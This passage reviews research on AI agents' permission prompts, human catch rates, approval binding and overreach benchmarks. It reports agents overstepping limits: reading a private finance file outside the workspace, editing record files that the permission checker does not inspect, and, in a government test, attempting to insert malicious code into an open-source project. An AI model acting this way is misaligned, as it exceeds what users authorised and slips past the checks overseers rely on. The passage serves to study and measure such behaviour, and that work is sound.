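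An agent can sometimes find the answer without the user. Wang, Liu and Wang model agents that can search existing records for a missing detail, ask the user, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Let ρ be the chance that the records contain the detail, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

s(k) = ρα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − ρ + ρ(1 − α)ᵏ)

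With ρ at 60% and α at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that only the user knows. In the branch case, the agent could look up who had worked on a branch, but there is probably no record of whether the user meant the server at all.

When an agent should ask a question depends on what else it can do. An agent with other work left can be better off asking early, because the user can answer while it keeps working, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. If several agents share one user, the best question to answer first depends on all the waiting questions, so ranking them one agent at a time doesn't give the best order. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other.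 In 864 simulated cases, it cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. They assume that every answer is correct, so their model leaves out the catch rate.

Many agents ask for confirmation only at the end of a task, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the later steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) observed eight people correcting agents and found that they regularly checked the work, diagnosed the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. Their model places checks where they minimise the expected time this process takes. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. Minimising time makes sense when the agent can redo a step, but when a mistake can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong person or deleting somebody's only copy of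 a file, the size of the loss should decide where the check goes.

### How often people notice

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. Someone who read every prompt would also approve 97% if only 3% of the actions were objectionable, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though a rejection may only mean that the user wants a better plan. People still seem to engage more with a question about how to do the task than with one about a single command.

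Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's checker, which judges actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

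Anthropic's figures for the cases where the two disagreed are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The checker let through 116 commands, and the testers refused six of them. A person who reviewed everything the checker allowed would therefore have caught about 5% of the remaining dangerous commands. For an action with a 2% chance of a $500 loss, the extra review is worth about 50 cents.

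With over a thousand testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The study's design is a bigger source of uncertainty. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose, while a developer would presumably look harder at a command that threatened their own project. The testers also knew that the vendor was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, although they didn't know what it was evaluating.

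The 89% figure also has limits. Auto mode is designed to block clearly dangerous commands, and the same checker approved 54% of the overreaching actions in the tests by Yang and colleagues, which looked routine. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the checker blocked in these sessions. The company was also testing its own product, as it was in its comparison of flagged sessions. The study is good evidence that people working through a stream of commands miss most of the dangerous ones, but weaker evidence of how much a checker outperforms an attentive owner.

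### Prompts that weaken later prompts

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's stayed the same. If the prompts caused that decline, each one takes time and also lowers the catch rate on later prompts by about a quarter of a point (12 points over 50 prompts). Suppose 50 more prompts will follow, each with a 2% chance of a $500 loss, for a total expected loss of $500. Lowering the catch rate by a quarter of a point then costs about $1.25, which nearly cancels the $1.36 that the prompt was worth. This estimate is rough, because the decline may not be steady and people in long sessions may differ in other ways.

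*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of prompts, called the capacity, then loses two percentage points with each further prompt until the catch rate reaches 20%. A system combining rules and a language model rated 125 coding-agent actions for risk, and Turan varied how many of them went to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 prompts, the safest setting sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, those rates fell to 22% and 39%.

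The simulation had no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. It still shows that asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively, even without counting the user's time.

Software could estimate a particular user's catch rate by testing the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user notices, and tracking whether the user disagrees with the agent less often over time. A few tests give only a rough estimate, since someone who catches eight out of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Each test also uses up some of the user's attention.

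### Standing rules that postpone the decision

Rules set in advance should reduce the number of prompts, and Yan tested whether they also stop more overreach. In August 2026, 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry supervised the simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Of these participants, 34 allowed or denied each action. Another 44 decided only on the ten actions a model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

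| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model flags some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including rule-writing |

After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with flagged actions, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

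Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving those decisions until later, and chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these, and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule there would have blocked only overreaching actions, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

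Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who judged every action. Selection explains part of the gap, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt, but it can't explain all of it. For example, 19 of the 31 participants who saw a prompt about $12 travel insurance approved it. Even if the four in the group who didn't see it would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 35% among those who judged every action.

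Participants with standing rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt, and those who approved every action spent about eight, so haste doesn't explain the difference either. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel the agent was already under control, but the study can't show why they approved more. Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter, since the group that saw only the ten flagged actions blocked no more overreach than the group that saw all 18.

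The study, including questionnaires, took participants about 11 minutes on average, and the simulation put nobody's money or data at risk. The four categories were broad, so some people may have chosen "ask" because no available rule fitted. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended. Among the 94 people from the randomised phase, the gap between that group and people who approved every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the later recruits didn't create it.

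All three groups stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants saw prompts in plain language and only had to supervise the agent, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command in the middle of other work. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that a prompt's wording and setting strongly affect the catch rate. At the 59.6% catch rate Yan found when people had to approve every action, reviewing an action with a 2% chance of a $500 loss would be worth $5.96.

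### What practitioners say about their approvals

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee recalled seeing similar requests again and again and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and didn't read anything.

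Practitioners also described sensible ways of deciding which requests to check closely. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. These habits work only if the permission prompt makes the risk clear. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

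The participants were volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, who described their own behaviour. In the survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, even allowing for different people and settings. The interviews are more useful for showing why people approve actions. A person may click "allow" because the action is right, because a deadline is close, or because the agent is working in a sandbox where mistakes don't matter. Software that records only the click will treat these approvals as the same preference.

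Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging, and the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a file of passwords may object to that step alone, or to any method that requires a password. The paper recommends that tools let users say which they mean.

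### What a yes covers

An approval protects the user only if it applies to the action the agent then takes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. European payment rules set a precedent for the second condition by tying the code a customer enters to the amount and the payee, so that the code stops working if either changes.

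Their design puts a gateway on a separate computer between the agent and its tools. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The gateway turns the tool call into a standard record that includes every argument.
2. It writes the prompt from that record, and puts any explanation from the agent in a separate area marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs a digest, which is a short code computed from the record.
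4. The gateway runs the stored action once, provided the approval hasn't expired.

If the agent changes a recipient after the user says yes, the digest no longer matches.

The text of a command may not fully determine its effect. Suppose a user approves deleting every server branch whose name begins with "old-", and three branches match. A minute later, a colleague uploads a fourth. The same command would now delete a branch the user never saw. To limit the approval to what the user saw, the gateway would have to expand the pattern, show the three names, and allow only those branches to be deleted, provided they haven't changed since.

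Kodathala and colleagues could measure this binding in eight existing agent systems, and in four of them something could still change the action after approval. They also used 15 language models as reviewers to test how the source of the prompt affects the decision. The models caught 30% of manipulated requests when the prompt came from the agent's own description, and 98% when the gateway wrote it. The models refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

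The study included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how much a better prompt would help a person. In simulations of a user who gets tired, a flood of requests still got a bad action approved about half the time. Binding ensures that the action matches the prompt, but the user still has to read the prompt.

An approval in this design lasts for one use unless the user grants more. A standing approval fixes every argument except those the user explicitly leaves open. It also has a maximum number of uses, an end date, and bounds on the open arguments. For example, Emily could let her agent send up to 20 emails to her accountant before the end of the quarter, with the address fixed and the choice of invoice left to the agent.

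### When questions can become rare

Users will put up with more questions at first if the agent learns to ask fewer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether an agent can do this safely when some mistakes are irreparable. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these chances. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

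R_T = ∏ μ_t(mentor's action) − ∏ μ_t(agent's action)

The aim is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. This is stricter than the usual aim in learning theory, which only requires the average loss per step to shrink. An agent could meet the usual aim and still cause several disasters, as long as they were rare.

In general, no agent can both ask rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe. Suppose there are many groups of situations, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find it in the others. An agent that rarely asks will never ask about most groups, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess may carry only a small risk, but the risks compound over a long run. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that worst-case regret then approaches 1, so in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor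 would have avoided.

Both aims become achievable under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, and K is a constant. The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random intervals to update the weights, and otherwise follows a policy chosen according to them. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor hasn't shown it in a situation close enough to the current one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also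 get useful work done and can't undo their mistakes.

The agent's questions become rare very slowly. In the 2025 paper, the bound on their number grows roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constant factors, that allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one dimension, and about 534,000 with ten. With ten dimensions, the bound falls to one question in ten steps only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it needs to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly.

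A real user also differs from the mentor in these proofs. The mentor's policy is fixed, but people in Yan's study sometimes approved actions after earlier saying "never" to them. The mentor also demonstrates the right action, while a user answering a permission prompt only says yes or no to the agent's proposal. Someone might approve "delete these 40 branches" when they would have deleted only 12 themselves.

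The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. A mentor with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step would get through 1,000 steps without one only 37% of the time, and the guarantee is that the agent will do nearly as well. If the user misses most dangerous commands, an agent that matches the user's decisions will allow most of them too. A permission checker should ask more readily when an action is unlike those the user has already judged, but it should not assume the answer is right.

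Sometimes nobody is available to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor, whom the agent could ask for help, with an option to abstain. In the worst case, an algorithm that always acts on the first round can do infinitely badly on average. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions help. An agent working overnight could abstain by leaving a deletion it is unsure about until its user is back.

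### Approvals as training labels

Bayes' rule shows how much an approval should change a checker's estimate. Suppose the user would object to an action with probability p if they examined it properly, catches a share r of such actions, and never refuses one they want. After an approval, the chance that they would object is

p(1 − r)/(1 − pr)

| Chance of objection before asking | After approval, 13.6% catch rate | After approval, 60% catch rate | After approval, 90% catch rate |
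|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 17.8% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

At the testers' catch rate, an approval gives the checker almost no information. Repeated approvals help only if the user judges each action afresh. Ten independent approvals at that rate would reduce a 20% chance of objection to about 5.5%, but ten clicks from someone who has stopped reading are no more informative than one. A refusal is usually more informative, because the user had to break a habit of approving to give it.

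This is a problem for any checker that learns from the record. If the record resembled Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the dangerous commands in it would be labeled "approved". More such data would only make the checker more confident in the wrong boundary. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves count as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

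A developer can still learn from approvals by recording their context, including how many prompts came before and whether the agent was working in a disposable environment. Approvals from early in a session, or from users who catch planted errors, deserve more weight. Decisions about whole plans may be better evidence of what users want than decisions about single commands, because users push back on plans much more often. For Emily's agent, one careful answer to a list of ten messages, shown with their senders and subjects, is probably a better label than ten approvals of a delete command.

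## Measuring how often agents cross the boundary

Measuring how often agents overreach requires a reference for which actions the user would approve. Logs of users' approvals are a poor reference because people approve many actions they would refuse if they looked carefully. For many requests, nobody can write a single correct reference either.

It helps to count clear cases and disputed cases separately. Nine of the 16 kinds of branch are off-limits under both readings of "clean up old branches", and six disputed kinds are off-limits under only one. Suppose an agent deletes 100 branches over many runs, of which four belong to the nine forbidden kinds and 20 to the six disputed ones. Its overreach rate is between 4% and 24%. A tester who scores against one reading will report a single number in that range, and readers won't know that the other reading could have given a different number.

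Most researchers avoid the range by writing tasks for which they set the correct answers. They can list the actions an agent must not take or the objects it may change.

### AuthorizationBench and its forbidden actions

Zhang and colleagues, who reported overreach in about a fifth of their test runs, built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench (October 2026), from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instruction. They found the cases on social media and forums and in news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each one into a contract:

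A = (I, C, O)

I is the user's instruction, C is a set of completion criteria, and O is the set of actions that count as overreach in that case. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in C, and overreaches if it includes at least one action in O. A run can do both. For the coding agent that consulted a forum, the correct fix meets a criterion in C, and posting from the user's account is an action in O.

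Zhang and colleagues then wrote 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, bringing the total to 286 tasks. The agent can finish every task without overreaching, but no access control stops it from overreaching. A language model plays the user. It answers only when the agent writes to it, agrees to proposals within the request, refuses the listed actions, and never volunteers where the limit is.

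Each task ran once in each of 24 configurations, which combined four models, low and high reasoning effort, and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents overreached in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of Z.ai's GLM 5.3.

Agents overreached in 19.1% of completed runs, so completing a task did not mean that an agent had stayed within its bounds. Agents also overreached in some unfinished runs. In one, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps before completing the task.

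The average overreach rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), but two of the models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

Agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures than under attacks. The ordinary pressures included a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the assigned one, and a permitted method that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the type of pressure, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under planted malicious text. Developers have worked hard to make agents resist planted instructions, which may explain some of the gap. The gap also depends on how persuasive the researchers made each version, and a more skilful attacker might reverse it.

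Agents overreached about as often when the forbidden action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%). The difference was not significant when Zhang and colleagues treated each of the 91 pairs of tasks as one observation (p = 0.12). Treating all 2,184 matched pairs of runs as independent lowered the p-value to 0.002, but this overstates the evidence because the same 24 configurations attempted every pair of tasks, and runs on the same task are not independent evidence about tasks.

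### Agents that asked the user

Agents contacted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

This is a correlation, and cautious behaviour could produce both the questions and the lower rate. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent contacted the user, the first contact came after the first overreach, too late to prevent it. If we count those 214 runs as runs without a question, the overreach rates become 4.9% for agents that asked and 25.2% for the others. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of asking, because an agent that overreaches on its first step has no chance to ask beforehand. To measure the effect, researchers would have to assign agents at random to ask or not.

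The simulated user also refused forbidden proposals far more reliably than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

### What a list of forbidden actions leaves unscored

An advantage of taking the forbidden actions from documented cases is that each original label rests on an outside source that regarded the action as overreach, rather than on a benchmark designer's guess about what is customary. A narrow list is also fairly easy to apply. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who labeled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on overreach in 97.

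One of the three disagreements involved a kind of case that is still hard to judge. A user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human labeler considered the extra details overreach. The model judge found no match because the listed violation was sending the full export, with guest lists and access codes.

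The same narrowness means that an agent can overreach in a way nobody listed and still get a clean score. The 19.2% rate is therefore probably too low for these tasks, but it may be too high for ordinary use because every task is derived from a case in which an agent went wrong. Neither this rate nor the higher one that Ji and colleagues found on the deliberately vague requests in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* measures how often agents overstep in ordinary use, which would require a sample of normal requests.

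Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration. The agent overreached at least once in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. If every run had an independent 19% chance of overreach, that figure would be about 47%. Overreach therefore seems to recur in particular combinations, and testers would learn more from trying new cases than from repeating old ones.

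### AmPermBench and its permitted targets

Yang and colleagues' 128 operations tasks come from AmPermBench, which takes the opposite approach. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built it to test Claude Code's auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. For each request, they listed the objects the agent may change and those it must preserve. For "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent may cancel that one job, and cancelling any other counts as overreach.

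This covers violations that nobody anticipated, as long as they affect an object in the environment. It works well for jobs, branches and files, which a program can list, but it would work less well when the agent contacts Emily's accountant or calls an airline, because the problem may be what the agent says.

The list of permitted objects is exact, but the request may not justify it. Ji and colleagues say they label objects by mechanically applying the limits in the request. But they kept the same permitted set after dropping "my" from the broadest requests, so the labels still relied on an ownership limit that was no longer in those requests.

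The tasks in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) reduce this problem. Each task has a rule of the kind companies write down, such as a requirement for consent, and comes in two versions. The request, policy, tools and records are identical except for one deciding fact, such as whether the customer consented, so an agent that always goes ahead or always refuses will fail one of the versions. A program scores each version from the log of tool calls and the final state of the records.

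In April 2026, Ji and colleagues recorded 253 actions that changed something, 142 of which were overreach. Auto mode let through 115 of the overreaching actions (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones. Of the 115 it missed, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode doesn't check. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored files, it often edited the file in which the simulated system kept its records. Among the actions that were checked, auto mode missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. The importance of the gap in coverage outside this study depends on how many projects keep live records in files the agent can edit.

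A language model also labeled the actions in this study. A person checked 50 of the labels and disagreed with six. Ji and colleagues report that reversing those six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But if the unchecked labels are disputable at the same 12% rate, about 30 of the 253 are open to dispute. The miss rate would still be high, but it is less certain than reversing only six labels suggests.

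### What incident collections can show

Benchmarks contain only the situations their designers thought of, so reports of real failures help check them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure, some under more than one type. The type closest to overreach, which the paper calls boundary violation, covers 261 incidents. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

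The category includes more than actions outside the approval boundary. In 170 of the 261 incidents, the user was involved at every step. In one of these, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, which is a bad result but not much like an agent exceeding its authority. The other 91 incidents, in which the system worked more independently, are closer to that.

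Boundary violations make up 38% of the collection, but this figure can't show how often agents overreach, because nobody recorded how many tasks they completed without incident. News coverage also favours severe outcomes and consumer products. It rarely includes failures that a company caught internally or that nobody noticed, and it would not have included Emily's deleted promotions.

Even the public record is incomplete. Wang and colleagues drew the 695 incidents from two repositories with a total of 3,754 records. They checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 228 relevant incidents, roughly a quarter of the total.

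Comparisons within the collection are risky too. Boundary violations account for almost the same share of incidents at low autonomy (170 of 453) as at high autonomy (91 of 242). Autonomy may still make a difference, because the high-autonomy incidents mostly involve newer products, and reporters may choose the two kinds of story differently. The repositories also don't record how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result.

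Incident collections are better at revealing kinds of failure that nobody has tested. For example, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place. A benchmark designer who thinks only about the user's own files would probably not include that case.

### Unsanctioned actions in a July 2026 test

One well-documented incident does have a total. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing whether agents could solve cybersecurity challenges. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems.

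The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). The actions targeted real people and organisations, but they failed, and the institute knows of no harm. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*).

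The 19 actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be about 4.5% to 14%. But the runs covered seven models, and 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The pooled rate is therefore a poor estimate of any one model's rate. The conditions were also far from ordinary use, since the agents had an offensive task and fewer safeguards than a public product.

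The incident is more informative about detection. The challenges tested whether agents could solve them, and the institute learned of the agents' other activity through network monitoring. A test that records only success can miss overreach that the test itself provokes. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, a tendency that may lead an agent to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

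### Why published miss rates differ so much

Published miss rates for permission checkers range from 11% to 93%. Most of the spread is explained by differences in which actions each researcher counted. The sampling ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | What counted as overreach | Actions | Miss rate | Sampling range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planted commands | A clearly dangerous command | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% |
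| Anthropic's staff sessions | Real actions that staff refused or somebody flagged | 52 | 17% | 9–30% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | A change outside the answer key | 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AmPermBench, actions auto mode checked | A change outside the answer key | 91 | 70% | 60–79% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | A change outside the answer key | 35 | 80% | 64–90% |
| AmPermBench, including unchecked file edits | A change outside the answer key | 142 | 81% | 74–87% |
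| Yang and colleagues, Codex | A change outside the answer key | 84 | 93% | 85–97% |

The labels probably account for most of the difference. In Anthropic's tests, the action was either plainly dangerous or something a person had objected to. In the other tests, it was often a routine command on an object that the answer key excluded but the request didn't mention as off limits. The same checker could do well on the dangerous commands and badly on the routine ones. Ji and colleagues say their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

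Some samples are also very small. With 24 actions, one more miss adds four percentage points. All the ranges in the table except 74–87% treat every action as independent, so their true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The 74–87% range allows for several actions coming from one request.

A checker's miss rate also depends on the agent. Claude Code's checker received 91 overreaching actions on the AmPermBench tasks in April, but only 24 when Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks with newer models. The two teams counted actions differently, so the comparison is rough. If an agent stops proposing obvious overreach, the cases left for its checker are harder, so the miss rate can rise even as the user becomes safer.

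Users are more directly affected by how often a task ends with a change they didn't authorize. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, this happened in 13 of 128 tasks for Claude Code, 24 for Qwen Code and 54 for Codex. These figures reflect both how often the agent attempts unauthorized changes and how often the checker blocks them, but they depend on the same disputed answer key.

False-block rates also vary with the kind of work. Claude Code's checker blocked 37% of authorized actions on the operations tasks but about 12% on a set of banking and messaging tasks. Combining a miss rate from one kind of work with a false-block rate from another can therefore produce a pair of rates that nobody has observed together.

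### What the rates mean when overreach is rare

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are overreach, and the checker has auto mode's published error rates of 17% for misses and 0.4% for false blocks.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 overreaching actions | about 8 | about 2 |
| 9,990 authorized actions | about 40 | about 9,950 |

The checker blocks about 48 actions, and only about one in six of those is blocked correctly. A user who sees mostly needless blocks may decide the checker is useless and turn it off, even though it stops eight of the ten actions they would have objected to.

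Overall accuracy would again favour allowing everything, which is right 99.9% of the time, against about 99.6% for this checker.

If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were overreach, the same error rates would give 830 correct blocks, 170 misses and only 36 needless blocks, so about 96% of the blocks would be correct. The share of correct blocks is therefore a poor measure of a checker unless we also know how often the agent overreaches.

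Rarity is also why researchers rely on tests designed to provoke overreach. To estimate a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points, they need about 217 overreaching actions. If one in every 1,000 actions overreaches, finding that many means labeling about 217,000 actions from ordinary use. Benchmarks supply enough examples with far less labeling, but a rate measured on them may not hold in ordinary work.

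### A protocol for reporting overreach

Researchers need to take as much care with labels as with rates. In *SudoBench* (2026), two language models judged why agents had refused requests. They marked many reasons as ambiguous when they saw truncated responses, but most of that ambiguity disappeared when they saw the full text. The two judges agreed on 95.5% of the refusals that one of them attributed to missing authorization but on only 38.0% of those it considered unrelated to authorization, a weakness that a single agreement figure would have hidden.

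Researchers also must decide how to handle disputed cases. In a benchmark on software vulnerabilities, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, moves disputed samples into an unscored pool and never relabels them. This keeps wrong labels out of the score. But in a test of permission checking, the same practice would remove many of the cases nearest the boundary, which are the hardest for checkers.

A reasonable protocol would run as follows:

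1. Before the agent starts, the person making the request writes down what it may change and what it must leave alone. The agent and checker see only the request. If no real user is available, the researchers say whose judgment they used instead.
2. Two people who did not build the agent or the checker label every action separately. They see the full record up to that action, but not the checker's decision. If there are too many actions, a model can label the rest, and people check a sample of each label it gives.
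3. The labelers mark each action as authorized, overreach or disputed, and the researchers keep both original labels. They ask the user about disagreements where they can. Any action still in dispute stays in the results, which show the rates with all such actions counted as authorized and again with all of them counted as overreach.
4. The researchers report the miss rate and the false-block rate together, from the same set of tasks, with the number of actions behind each. Their error ranges treat actions from one request as a group.
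5. Beside those two rates, they give the share of actions that were overreach and the share of tasks that ended with an unauthorized change. They also state which limits appeared in the requests and what information the checker could see.
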